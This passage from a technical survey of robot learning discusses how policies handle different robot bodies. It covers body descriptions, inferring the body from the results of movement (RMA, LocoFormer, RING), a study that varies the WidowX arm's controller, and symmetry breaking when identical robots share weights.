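(These means come from the paper's scores for individual robots. Its own averages for the last two rows, 0.54 and 0.41, also count the three training robots, which every version handled almost perfectly.)

The policy with the most information about its body did worst. Lin and colleagues plotted the descriptions and found that each robot's descriptions formed a separate cluster, even after masses and other properties had been randomly varied over a wide range. A policy can therefore use the description as a name and learn one way of walking for each cluster. A new robot's description falls outside all three clusters. The straight line in the earlier example failed similarly, since it fitted three robots well but had little to do with the rule that connected them.

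They also point out that different bodies can behave alike, as when a heavier robot has stronger motors to match. A policy that receives the masses and motor strengths may treat two such robots differently unnecessarily. Without these inputs, it has to rely on what the training robots have in common. The same reasoning may explain why robot names hurt transfer in the July 2026 preprint on action interfaces.

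### Describing how the joints connect

Patel and Song (2024) had more success with a body description in *GET-Zero*, which used far more bodies that were also far more alike. They removed different combinations of joints from a four-fingered robot hand with 16 joints, which produced 236 possible hands. They trained a separate policy for each hand to turn a cube, and kept the 44 hands that could rotate it fully within 30 seconds. A single network then learned to imitate all 44 policies.

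The network is a transformer with one token for each joint. The token contains the joint's angle, its target angle and its position relative to the joint before it in the finger. Patel and Song add terms to the attention score between joints $i$ and $j$ that depend on how the hand connects them:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + s_{\phi(i,j)} + p_{ij} + c_{ij}.$$

The first term is the ordinary score, calculated from the two tokens' contents. In the second term, $\phi(i,j)$ is the number of links between the joints, and training sets one value of $s$ for each distance. The values $p_{ij}$ and $c_{ij}$ depend on whether joint $i$ comes before or after joint $j$ in the same finger, and on how far apart they are. Distant joints can still exchange information directly, so this design avoids passing it through many joints in between, which Kurin and colleagues had blamed for the weakness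 of policies whose connections follow the body's structure.

The network also has to predict where each joint is in space. It can't do this properly without combining the joint angles with the way the joints connect, so the exercise encourages it to use the description. Patel and Song tested the result in simulation and measured how fast the cube turned, in degrees per second:

| Policy | Training hands | New joint arrangements | Longer links | Both changes |
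|---|---|---|---|---|
| GET-Zero | 16.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 | 9.8 |
| No information about connections | 14.8 | 8.7 | 12.9 | 8.1 |
| Joints numbered in order | 15.0 | 6.5 | 14.4 | 6.3 |

The 44 separate policies averaged 16.5 on the training hands, so the single shared policy nearly matched them. On new joint arrangements, information about the connections improved speed by 16%. The position-prediction task helped only when the policy also had that information. Without it, the task made the policy slightly worse on new hands, presumably because the network lacked the inputs needed to predict positions.

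Results on real hands were more mixed. GET-Zero turned the cube faster than the version without connections on most of them, but on a hand with no index finger it dropped the cube 16 times in three minutes. Patel and Song doubt that the policy would work on a different model of hand. The hand description it uses leaves out motor strength, friction, joint limits and finger shape, which were the same on all their hands.

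Suzuki, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Morphology into Transformers for Cross-Robot Policy Learning*, added similar information to π0.5. They gave its action-producing part a token for each joint, and in every second layer a joint's token could gather information only from the joints next to it. They also supplied twelve numbers for each joint, including its type, the direction of its axis and its limits. A small module turns these numbers into a scale $\gamma_j$ and a shift $\beta_j$ for joint $j$'s token $z_j$:

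$$\tilde{z}_j = (1+\gamma_j)\odot z_j + \beta_j,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry.

They first trained and tested this policy on a Franka alone. Average success on three simulated tasks rose from 19.7% for ordinary π0.5 to 36.0% with the joint tokens, 36.9% with the restricted attention added, and 47.4% with all three changes. These gains are large, but they can't have come from learning which robot the policy controlled, because there was only one robot and its description never changed. The description may instead have helped the network distinguish the Franka's joints from one another.

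The extra capacity may also have helped. When Suzuki and colleagues gave each joint additional tokens but left out the twelve numbers, success reached 47.3%, almost the same as with the numbers. The complete version did much better than ordinary π0.5 on two of the tasks but worse at putting a cube in a bowl, where success fell from 18.3% to 5.7%.

In a second experiment they trained one policy on the Franka and a smaller arm, the SO101. The body description helped the policy learn faster: after 50,000 training steps, average success across the two arms was 15.5%, against 5.0% for ordinary π0.5. By 125,000 steps the gap had narrowed, with success rates of 20.7% and 17.5%. Both test robots had been in the training data, so the images and the number of joints already distinguished them, and an ordinary network could learn to use those cues given time. The experiment did not test whether the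 description helps with a third robot.

### Training on 800,000 simulated arms

With only three humanoids, a network can easily use each body description as just a name. In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this much harder by generating hundreds of thousands of bodies. Software combined joints, links and grippers at random, then discarded arms that collided with themselves or couldn't reach typical grasps. Only about one candidate in 250 passed both checks. A planner then produced successful demonstrations of picking up, placing, opening and closing. The dataset contains 1,029,605 demonstrations from 800,196 arms. Most arms therefore appear in only one or two demonstrations, so memorising a response for each would be of little use.

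OmniAct's description is a graph with a node for each joint and for points such as the fingertips. For each camera, software uses the arm's geometry, its current joint angles and the camera's position to calculate each node's position and axis direction relative to that camera. The description therefore changes as the arm moves and relates the arm to the objects in view, unlike a URDF file, which stays the same wherever the arm is. It also shows which part of the scene the controlled arm occupies, which a list of link lengths cannot.

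The network outputs a movement for each joint and one for the gripper. In simulation, Fan and colleagues tested it on arms and scenes absent from training. It succeeded in 63.0% of 2,000 episodes, compared with 17.8% for a version of π0.5 trained on Franka data. The best alternative, which had the same demonstrations and camera views but no graph, reached 57.9%, so the fairest estimate of the graph's benefit in simulation is 5.1 percentage points. A network with enough varied training can evidently infer much of what it needs from images and other readings.

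Cutting the number of training arms had a larger effect. Training on half as many arms lowered success by 6.5 points, and training on an eighth as many lowered it by 26.8. The smaller sets also contained fewer demonstrations, so the reduced variety of bodies may not explain all of this loss.

The graph appeared to matter more on a real arm near the edge of the training range. Fan and colleagues tested a Franka and an OpenYAM, neither of which was in OmniAct's training data, in twenty pick-and-place attempts each. The OpenYAM had a shorter reach than about 99% of the training arms.

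| Policy | Franka | OpenYAM |
|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Same demonstrations and views, no graph | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MolmoAct2, in a version trained for each arm | 14 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| LAP-3B | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

A difference of 13 successes to none is unlikely to be chance, although it comes from a single arm. LAP-3B failed even though it had some success on another YAM arm in earlier tests. Gripper commands evidently don't hide every difference between bodies, at least when the gripper and the arm's proportions are unusual.

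OmniAct also changed how it reached for objects to suit the arm. When an object lay at the edge of a small arm's reach, the policy approached it from the side, with the gripper tilted about 20 degrees from the table. With the OpenYAM, which could easily reach the same distance, the policy came down from above. If it had planned the same gripper path for both arms, the path would have been difficult or impossible for the smaller one. But Fan and colleagues did not repeat this comparison without the graph, so the policy may have based its approach partly on the images.

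### Language models driving robots

A general-purpose language model can use a body description written in ordinary text. Its training data may also include text about commercial robots, so the name "Unitree G1" could work as a partial description.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several models on a simulated G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes in different scenes, then attempted the task in ten new scenes with only the notes and code it had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol with 41.

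After practice, a model could have its own written account of how the robot moves and which commands work. This account would be a body description based on experience, and it could include details that a manufacturer's file leaves out. It was not enough for every task. The models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine. Since every model controlled the same type of robot, the results don't show how well one model would switch between bodies.

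*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) tested models on several bodies, including a Franka arm, a four-legged robot and the G1. A model's score depended as much on the robot and the control method as on the model. No model got the G1 to stand up from the floor. The models did much better when they could give simple steering commands to a separate network that had already learned to control the legs. That network handled the body, as a low-level controller does for an arm.

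Fan and colleagues also tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, on their randomly generated arms, which had no product pages it could have memorized. It succeeded in 41.1% of episodes on the tasks it attempted, compared with 64.7% for OmniAct with the same number of steps. GPT-6 Astra reached 54.8% with twice as many steps, because it kept trying new approaches after failures.

### What happens when the label is wrong

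The experiments above mostly test a label or description by removing it. This shows how much the input adds when the other cues remain, but not whether the policy would follow the input or those cues if they disagreed. They never disagree in ordinary training data, so a network can rely on either and reach the same training loss, as with the arm and the laboratory wall.

A test with a false label would show whether a policy relies on the label or the camera. Suppose an experimenter connects a policy to silver robot A but supplies white robot B's label. A policy that relies on the label will output B's command of −2 cm and move the gripper the wrong way, while one that relies on the camera will output +2 cm. A command in between would suggest that the policy combines the two. Either of the first two policies could score perfectly in a test with correct labels, but they would behave very differently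 if an installer selected the wrong robot from a menu.

GET-Zero tests something close to a false label, applied to joints instead of robots. One version numbers the joints and learns a code for each number. If a new hand lacks an early joint, the number of every later joint drops by one, so each receives the code learned for the joint before it. On new joint arrangements, this version turned the cube 26% more slowly than the version without numbers. The angles and positions in each token were still correct, so the network must have given the misplaced codes considerable weight.

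Patel and Song also report that reversing the joint order in an earlier model, MetaMorph, cut its performance by about 75%. The reversed order is an equally valid list of the same joints, but the network had learned to rely on the original order. Whoever writes a body description therefore has to follow the conventions of the training data as well as measure the robot correctly.

These results concern policies that receive joint readings but no camera images, and they might not hold for policies that use images. When Xing and colleagues gave a policy an instruction that conflicted with its camera view, the policy usually followed the view, even though the instruction named the task. A robot's name in the same prompt might have just as little influence, and a test that used only correct names would not reveal this.

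## Inferring the body from the results of movement

A false label or a misleading background does less harm if the policy can also use the results of its own commands. If a command of +2 cm sends the gripper left, the robot probably isn't silver robot A, even if it is labeled as A. After each command, a policy with memory can therefore compare the resulting motion with the command, revise its estimate of the body and use the new estimate to choose the next command.

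### Updating on the result of a movement

Let $h_t$ be the interaction history up to time $t$, and let $p(b \mid h_t)$ be the probability of body $b$ given that history. After the next command and its result, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(b \mid h_{t+1}) \propto p(b \mid h_t)\; p_b(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t).$$

The last factor is the probability of the new observation if body $b$ had carried out command $a_t$. Dividing by the total over all bodies makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula assumes that the current observation includes everything about the robot's physical state that affects its next movement. The choice of command is not evidence about the body, because the policy chose it using only the history it already had.

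*Reflective VLA* (2026) uses this reasoning to justify giving a VLA a record of observations, actions and consequences. The paper's hidden variable covers the camera's position relative to the robot, the robot's calibration and any systematic error in how the motors respond. The system relies on a transformer learning to approximate the probabilities from inputs that include this history, and never calculates them directly.

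Suppose someone has moved robot B to the dark table where robot A usually stood, so the policy starts with a 90% probability that it controls A. It sends a small test command of +0.5 cm, which would move A's gripper 0.5 cm to the right and B's 0.5 cm to the left. The camera measures the movement with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5 cm. If the camera reads $d$ centimetres, counting rightward as positive, the odds of A against B change by a factor of

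$$\frac{\exp\!\big(-(d-0.5)^2 / (2 \times 0.5^2)\big)}{\exp\!\big(-(d+0.5)^2 / (2 \times 0.5^2)\big)} = e^{4d}.$$

Three such tests might go as follows:

| Test | Camera reading | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before moving | | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| First | −0.6 cm | 0.82 to 1 | 45% |
| Second | −0.4 cm | 0.16 to 1 | 14% |
| Third | −0.5 cm | 0.02 to 1 | 2% |

The false cue from the table no longer has any influence, though the gripper is now about 1.5 cm farther from the cup. A larger test movement would have been quicker. With a command of +1 cm, the factor is $e^{8d}$, so a single reading of −1 cm would cut the probability of A from 90% to 0.3%. Near a full cup, however, smaller movements are safer.

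A command of zero would move neither robot, so the result would not show which one the policy controls. The squared-error policy outputs zero when A and B are equally likely, so it never gets the evidence it needs to do better. Reinforcement learning can teach a policy to make a test movement, as long as training counts later reward.

More movement doesn't always help, because the history has to distinguish between the possible causes, as *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) points out. Waving an arm through empty air can reveal a reversed sign, but it may not show how hard the arm will push when something blocks it.

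### Explicit estimates and learned memory

In system identification, software estimates named physical quantities, such as the weight of a payload, and passes them to the policy. An engineer can check that estimate by weighing the payload. But someone has to choose the quantities beforehand, and some changes, such as extra mass and weaker motors, can be hard to tell apart.

The alternative is to give the network its recent history and train it only to control the robot well. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *DexFormer* for grasping with three models of robot hand. They used reinforcement learning to train one policy on 300 simulated variants of these hands, with different link lengths, masses and inertias. The policy receives a short history of joint readings, contact forces, object positions and its own previous commands, but no label for the hand. It is not trained to estimate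 a finger's length, so its memory can hold any mixture of facts about the hand and the object that leads to better grasps.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as inferring the hand's shape and dynamics from history, but the policy may not need to move the hand to identify its model. Their shared action format pads missing finger joints with zeros, and the previous action is one of the policy's inputs, so the pattern of zeros could identify the model. The lengths and masses of a particular variant are harder to infer from this pattern.

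### Two earlier systems

In *GNM*, Shah, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) trained a navigation policy on more than 60 hours of driving and walking by six kinds of robot with different abilities. A TurtleBot, for example, can spin on the spot but can't cross bumps, while a radio-controlled car can cross small bumps but needs room to turn. Shah and colleagues gave the network the five previous camera images as an "embodiment context" instead of describing each robot by hand.

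They tested this on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot absent from the training data. The scores show average progress toward the goal:

| Context | Easy routes | Moderate routes | Hard routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Fixed set of earlier images | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Five most recent images | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A fixed set of images can show the camera's height and angle. Recent consecutive images also show how fast the robot moves and how tightly it turns, and Shah and colleagues attribute the further gain to this information. But recent images also show obstacles that have just left the camera's view, which would help any robot in a tight passage. GNM's context contains no commands, so the network can't directly compare the commanded movement with the resulting movement.

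*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) centers on comparing commanded movements with actual ones. RMA, short for Rapid Motor Adaptation, is software that adjusts the gait of the four-legged Unitree A1. The difference between a commanded joint movement and the actual one depends on hidden conditions such as payload and friction, so the robot's recent commands and movements carry information about those conditions.

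The training has two stages, both in simulation. In the first, the walking policy receives 17 numbers describing the hidden conditions, including the payload, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder compresses them into eight numbers $z$, and reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together. A real robot can't supply the 17 numbers, so the second stage trains another network $\phi$ to estimate the eight from the last half-second of states $x$ and actions $a$:

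$$\hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1}).$$

During this stage the simulated robot walks using $\phi$'s own estimates, which are inaccurate at first. The network therefore trains on stumbles as well as smooth walking.

Kumar and colleagues compared several versions in simulation, under conditions somewhat more extreme than those in training:

| What the walking policy received | Success |
|---|---|
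| True values of the eight numbers | 76.2% |
| RMA's estimate of the eight numbers | 73.5% |
| No information, with training to cope with all conditions | 62.4% |
| An estimate of the original physical quantities | 56.5% |

The explicit physical estimate did worse than no estimate. Kumar and colleagues conclude that recovering the physical quantities is difficult and unnecessary. They argue that the eight numbers don't have to be correct in a "ground truth" sense, as long as they lead to the right action.

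In one real test, the robot crossed an oily plastic sheet with its feet covered in plastic and succeeded in 90% of runs. In one run examined closely, two of the eight numbers changed when the robot began to slip and stayed changed while it walked on. The simulator represents friction with a single value, so this training doesn't teach the network to distinguish slippery feet from a slippery floor. The robot can therefore adapt to a change in its feet without representing it as a change in its body.

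### One million simulated bodies

In *The One RING*, Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) trained a navigation policy called RING on one million simulated bodies. Each body was a box of random size that rotated around a random point and had one or two cameras at random positions and angles. The policy received camera images and an instruction such as "find an apple", but no measurements of the body. It learned first from routes generated by a planning program, then by reinforcement learning.

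RING can move a robot 20 cm forward or back, turn it by 6 or 30 degrees, or signal that it has finished. Each robot's own controller carries out the movements, but the network still has to avoid gaps that are too low or narrow for the robot.

RING's training set included no real robot's measurements, but RING found its target in an average of 72.1% of attempts across five simulated robot set-ups, compared with 55.4% for the best policy trained on a single robot. Across four real platforms, it averaged 78.9%. These tests were small, with 18 tasks for the wheeled Stretch robot and 15 for the LoCoBot. Eftekhar and colleagues also asked five people to walk through a kitchen holding a phone and following RING's directions. They reached the target in 11 of 15 attempts, despite differing in height, stride and how they held the phone.

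From behind a bed, RING steered a low four-legged robot underneath it and the taller Stretch round it. Eftekhar and colleagues then tested a robot as tall as the Stretch but with its camera mounted low. This robot tried to go under the bed, collided with it and then went round. This behaviour was not in the demonstrations and emerged during reinforcement learning.

Under Bayes' rule, the low camera made a low body likely, and the collision then made it unlikely. But a policy could also learn to try another route whenever it gets stuck, without estimating the robot's height. At the next bed, a policy that had revised its height estimate should go round immediately, while one that had only learned to leave a blocked route might try to go underneath again.

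In an earlier version of the paper, Eftekhar, Weihs and colleagues reason that RING must infer its body because it isn't told which body it has. But a policy doesn't necessarily need to infer every aspect of its body. It can instead leave enough room for a wide robot whichever robot it controls, and some of RING's behaviour fits this explanation. When Eftekhar and colleagues added a small collision penalty during training, the collision rate fell from 7.8% to 4.0%, while success fell only from 67.6% to 66.3%. They describe the resulting policy as more conservative regardless of the body's size.

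The later version compares RING with a policy that also receives 19 numbers describing the body and cameras. Both policies controlled 2,000 random bodies in 2,000 scenes:

| | Success | Collision rate | Attempts without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RING | 67.6% | 7.8% | 46.9% |
| RING with a body description | 69.4% | 8.0% | 46.5% |

Chance could easily account for the difference in success, and the description did not reduce collisions. Eftekhar and colleagues suggest that the images may already supply most of the useful information. They also suggest that many collisions may involve objects that never come into view, in which case knowing the robot's width wouldn't help. Finally, they suggest that the network may need a better way of using the description.

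### Learning from a fall

A navigating robot can usually recover from a wrong guess about its height, but a walking robot that is wrong about its legs may fall before it has gathered enough evidence to correct itself. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) therefore let a policy retain information from before a fall.

LocoFormer trained in simulation on about 100,000 generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. An episode could include several attempts at walking, and memory carried over from one attempt to the next. Training maximised the reward over the whole episode, so a movement that caused an early fall could still increase the total reward if its result helped the robot walk later.

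Inferring the body this way requires a long memory. A transformer that attends to every past moment needs a lot of computation, so LocoFormer splits its history into segments of 128 steps and stores the internal states from the previous segment. Each layer can use stored states from one segment earlier, which already contain information from the segment before that. With six layers, information can reach the current step from 896 steps back, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps a second.

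Liu and colleagues tested the policy in simulation on ten commercial and research robots absent from training. The score is the robot's progress toward a goal, where 1 means that it arrived:

| Policy | Average over ten robots | TRON1, a biped without ankles |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, without practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after five seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Body description and a memory of 64 steps | 0.78 | 0.07 |
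| Separate policy trained for each robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The policy with a body description did much worse, but its memory covered only 1.3 seconds, and the description gave the robot's geometry, not its motor strength or other dynamics. The result therefore doesn't show that the description was useless or harmful. Testing a policy with both the description and the long memory would show whether the description adds anything. The type of memory also mattered, since a different kind of recurrent network trained under the same conditions as LocoFormer averaged only 0.37.

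The tests on damaged robots are harder to explain by general caution. When Liu and colleagues locked one knee of a walking Unitree Go2, the robot tipped forward, then shifted its weight back and walked on its other three legs within two or three seconds. The training had not included three-legged robots. When they cut off the lower half of every leg, the robot stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then began to move forward with large swings of its thighs. The robot also adapted to stilts that made its legs longer, relative to its body, than any in training.

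Researchers disabled the wheels on a wheeled version of the Go2 in software while the robot was rolling. Commands to the wheels stopped having their usual effect, and the policy switched to walking. When the wheels worked again, it went back to rolling. A camera image of the robot would have looked the same before and after the wheels were disabled.

LocoFormer's most direct test of learning from a fall used a two-legged robot with no ankle motors. The robot fell on the first attempt. On the third, with its earlier failures still in the network's memory, it walked stably and withstood pushes. The network's weights did not change between attempts, so the improvement must have come from the remembered attempts, apart from any luck in the starting conditions.

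### How much history is useful

Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, question whether this much memory is necessary. They return to explicit estimates, using a Unitree Go2 that might lose some range of motion in its legs or carry an unknown weight. One network estimates the joint limits and the body's mass from recent commands and sensor readings. A separate walking policy, trained on many versions of the robot, takes these estimates as its description of the body.

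Li and colleagues varied the length of the history and measured how accurately the network recovered the true values. Accuracy was best at around 50 steps, or one second, and longer histories improved it little or made it worse. They chose 20 steps as a compromise between accuracy and speed. When they changed the joint limits or added a weight while the simulated robot was walking, the estimates reached the new values within 0.4 seconds.

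The longest histories may have done worse here because they were harder for the network to learn from. Evidence from before a change of body can also mislead a policy, but that probably doesn't explain this result, because each training recording appears to have kept the same body throughout.

Four tenths of a second is much shorter than the several seconds over which LocoFormer kept improving, but the two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues measured how quickly a network could estimate a few known quantities, whereas LocoFormer also had to find a way to walk with a body unlike any in its training. A few steps might be enough to reveal that the lower legs are missing, but discovering that large swings of the thighs will move the robot forward might take much longer.

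In simulation, Li and colleagues compared a policy that used the explicit estimate with one that used a learned code in the style of RMA and one that went directly from history to action. The first two performed nearly as well as a policy given the true values, and the direct policy generally did worse than both. The direct policy followed LocoFormer's approach but apparently had the same short history as the other versions, so its result is only weak evidence about a policy with 18 seconds of memory.

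The success of the explicit estimate seems to conflict with RMA's result, where physical estimates were worse than none. The results may differ because the networks had to estimate different things. Li and colleagues varied only two properties in the data for their estimator, and a restricted joint affects motion differently from a heavy load. RMA had to separate 17 numbers, several of which could have similar effects.

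For the real robot, Li and colleagues chose the explicit version because they could inspect its estimates. They ran ten trials in each condition:

| Change to the robot | Fixed description of a normal Go2 | Estimated description |
|---|---|---|
| Front right leg limited to 10% of its range | 0% | 30% |
| Front right leg limited to 30% of its range | 20% | 80% |
| Extra load of 2.5 kg | 30% | 70% |
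| Extra load of 5 kg | 0% | 50% |

The comparison policy's input described an undamaged, unloaded Go2, so it effectively had a false body description. It still received joint readings, but these evidently did not make up for the wrong description. With the estimated description, the robot used its restricted leg as a crutch, and under a load it lowered its body and kept each foot on the ground longer.

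### One arm with six types of controller

Walking policies can practise on thousands of simulated bodies, whereas most policies for arms learn from human demonstrations. Some recent arm policies also use an interaction history. Qwen-RobotManip (*Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*, 2026) receives recent observations and actions from the current attempt and can adjust its behaviour without changing its weights.

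Yang and colleagues ran the clearest test of what an arm policy needs from such a history. They used the same WidowX arm throughout and varied its controller among six types. These differed in whether they took target positions or velocities, whether they worked with the joints or the gripper, and whether they yielded when the arm met resistance. Each type had four settings of its gains, the numbers that determine how strongly the controller pulls the arm toward its target. Nothing in the scene indicated which controller was in use.

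The controller affects the best way to do a task as well as the meaning of each command. To insert a USB plug with a soft controller, a demonstrator presses the plug against the port and slides it around until it finds the opening. With a stiff controller, the same motion would jam the plug, so the demonstrator aligns it before making contact. The best way to wipe a whiteboard also depended on stiffness. With low stiffness, pressing into the board succeeded 80% to 90% of the time and lightly tracing its surface 15% to 25%. With high stiffness, tracing succeeded 75% to 85% of the time, while pressing produced too much force.

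Engineers can convert commands from one controller to another. Ignoring velocity and gravity, suppose a controller with stiffness $K$ pulls a joint at position $q$ toward a target $q_d$ with torque $K(q_d - q)$. A controller with stiffness $K'$ produces the same torque if its target is

$$q'_d = q + \frac{K}{K'}(q_d - q).$$

If the new controller is twice as stiff, halving the distance to the target reproduces the original push, but it can't turn a demonstration of pressing into one of careful tracing.

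Yang and colleagues recorded 2,880 demonstrations, covering four tasks and all 24 combinations of controller and gains. They trained versions of π0.5 that received different information about the controller. In their own version, another network condenses three example trajectories into 256 tokens before the task begins. The examples include camera images and pair each command with the position the arm reached. The policy also receives a text description of the controller.

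In the main test, the policy had to do a task with a controller for which it had no demonstrations of that task. It had seen the task with other controllers, and the controller with other tasks:

| Information about the controller | No demonstrations of the pair | Five demonstrations of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Its true type and settings | 12% | 34% |
| Its dynamics, estimated from movement | 27% | 47% |
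| Example trajectories from another task | 50% | 69% |

With example trajectories of the same task under the same controller, success reached 75%, which Yang and colleagues treat as an upper bound.

They also excluded each controller type entirely from training. A policy trained on the pooled data without information about the controller succeeded 17.5% of the time on the unseen types. Adding demonstrations with converted commands lowered this to 15.0%, while the policy with example trajectories reached 50.3%. With unseen gain settings, the three approaches succeeded 28.5%, 23.5% and 52.0% of the time.

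The converted demonstrations probably did harm because they gave the network conflicting examples. After conversion, the same controller appeared with a pressing strategy in some demonstrations and a tracing strategy in others, much as ordinary pooled data mixes different demonstrators. In a separate comparison, converted data alone reduced success from 24% to 15%, but adding example trajectories raised it to 47%, and adding the text description raised it by only another three points.

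### Identifying a body and knowing how to use it

These results separate the dynamics $p_b(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t)$, which describe what a command will do on body $b$, from the demonstrator's policy $\pi_b(a \mid o, l)$, which describes which command a skilled person would choose. A network can model the dynamics accurately and still lack the policy, just as someone who understands exactly how a stiff arm responds might never have learned to insert a plug with it.

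The 12% result is weaker evidence for this distinction than it appears. A description of the true controller helps only if the network has learned what that description implies for the task. With few combinations of tasks and controllers in training, the network may have used the description as little more than a name, as the walking policy in H-Zero seems to have done. The description may therefore have contained enough information, even though the network couldn't use it.

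An accurate model of the dynamics can also be enough for a system that knows the goal and can search for a way to reach it. Such a system could simulate pressing and tracing on the whiteboard and pick whichever works. For RMA's walking policy, the search happened during training, when reinforcement learning found good movements for many combinations of payload, friction and motor strength. An estimate of the conditions was then enough to select among them. Yang and colleagues' policy learned by imitation instead of trial and error, so good movements had to come from examples.

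Those examples came from expert demonstrators who had adapted to the controller. This makes the study an impure test of whether a policy can identify its own body. When a demonstrator produced the history, the choice of command is evidence too, and Bayes' rule becomes

$$p(b \mid h_{t+1}) \propto p(b \mid h_t)\; \pi_b(a_t \mid o_t, l)\; p_b(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t).$$

Suppose a recording shows the cup 2 cm to the right and a demonstrator commanding +2 cm. The command reveals that the robot uses A's convention, even if the recording ends before the arm moves. If the policy itself issued the +2 cm command, it could not infer the convention until it observed the resulting movement.

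A policy trained only on demonstrators' histories could confuse these two cases. In its training data, a command of +2 cm toward a cup on the right always came from robot A. If the policy later samples that command by chance while controlling robot B, it may treat the command as evidence that it controls A, as if a demonstrator had chosen it. Training on histories that the policy itself produced, as in RMA and LocoFormer, avoids this mistake.

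Yang and colleagues' system also processes the example trajectories only once, at the start of each attempt, so it doesn't revise its summary of the controller as it acts. If the plug jams, for example, the summary stays the same, although the policy can still react to the current image and joint readings.

The policy succeeded 50% of the time with examples of moments of contact and 49% with long samples from whole trajectories, but only 30% with examples of movement through free space, however many it received. Contact shows both how far the arm yields to resistance and how the demonstrator dealt with that resistance, so either could explain the gap. In another test, the policy inserted a USB plug 35% of the time when given examples of inserting a tool bit, about three quarters of its success rate with examples of the USB task itself. The arm copied the gentle search along the surface, which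 suggests that the examples conveyed a strategy as well as the controller's stiffness.

*From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) recommends testing the same trained weights with matching context, mismatched context and no context. For the WidowX, a mismatched test could supply examples from a soft controller while a stiff one moves the arm. If the policy then pressed the plug against the port and jammed it, its strategy would be coming from the examples. To test self-identification, experimenters could replace the demonstrations with the policy's own earlier attempts. The policy could still infer from a jammed plug that the controller is stiff, but it would have to work out without a demonstration that it should align the plug first.

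## Several robots running the same weights in one scene

Suppose two YAM arms hold opposite ends of a laundry basket, and each runs its own copy of one policy. The type of body can't determine which arm should lead, because both arms are the same type. Each copy needs information that is true of its own robot and false of the other.

### Lewis's two gods

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Yet neither god knows which of the two he is.

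Lewis treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Learning a proposition can therefore only narrow down which world one lives in, and the gods already know which one that is. If a god found out that he was the one on the tallest mountain, he would learn something, but not a new proposition. He would ascribe to himself a property that only he has. In *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, Torre and Weber (2019) likewise argue that objective information alone cannot resolve such cases.

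Suppose two robots run copies of the same network, and both copies receive the same floor plan, overhead video and instruction, "the robot by the window takes the cup". The video shows which robot is by the window, but a copy with only these inputs can't determine whether that robot is the one it controls. A sharper video or a more detailed plan would not help.

The comparison with the gods fails for most real robots because they carry their own cameras. Lewis suspects that the gods' trouble might be that "they have an equally perfect view of every part of their world", so they can't identify the perspective they view it from. He contrasts them with Perry's character Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads his own biography and a detailed account of the library, and neither tells him who or where he is. But he can see the shelves around him, and he may be able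 to work it out by combining what he sees with what he has read. A robot with a wrist camera is more like Lingens than like the gods.

Two robots running the same weights in one scene can do their jobs even if the network has no information about which body it controls. The missing information matters only when the two robots should do different things.

### Two robots at a doorway

For example, two identical robots might face each other across a doorway wide enough for only one. The doorway looks the same from both sides, so both cameras return the same picture of an open doorway with a robot on the far side. The robots run the same policy, receive the same instruction $l$ and start at the same moment. The policy is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same command.

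Let $h_t^1$ and $h_t^2$ be the two robots' interaction histories up to time $t$, each recorded from that robot's own point of view, so that a command is recorded as "forward" rather than "east".

1. At the start, the histories match: $h_0^1 = h_0^2$.
2. If the histories match at time $t$, the commands match too, because $\pi_\theta(h_t^1, l) = \pi_\theta(h_t^2, l)$.
3. The robots have identical bodies, so matching commands move them in matching ways, and the scene still looks the same from both sides.
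4. Both cameras therefore return the same picture again, and the histories match at time $t+1$.

Repeating the last three steps shows that the two robots' commands are the same at every later time. One robot therefore can't go through while the other waits, so either both wait forever or they meet in the doorway.

Seen from above, one robot drives east whenever the other drives west. The argument assumes that the scene is unchanged by a half-turn. If one side is instead a left-right reflection of the other, each robot's camera picture is the mirror image of the other's. The robots' movements then stay mirrored only if flipping the picture always makes the policy steer the opposite way. Training doesn't guarantee this, so an ordinary policy might break that kind of tie by accident.

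Computer scientists proved the same result about networks of identical processors long before robots shared weights. In leader election, a standard problem in that field, exactly one processor must declare itself the leader. *Leader election*, a set of lecture notes, credits Dana Angluin with proving in 1980 that processors in a ring can't do this if they start without distinct identities. In *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), James Aspnes gives a general version for deterministic processors that exchange messages. If equivalent processors start in the same state, they can receive the same messages and enter the same states in every round, so when one declares itself the leader, all its equivalents do too.

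Engineers can usually avoid the problem by numbering the processors. *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks* acknowledges this but notes that identifiers can get lost or corrupted, and that it is unclear how processors could assign them without a central authority. Two robots from different owners that meet in a corridor would have no such authority.

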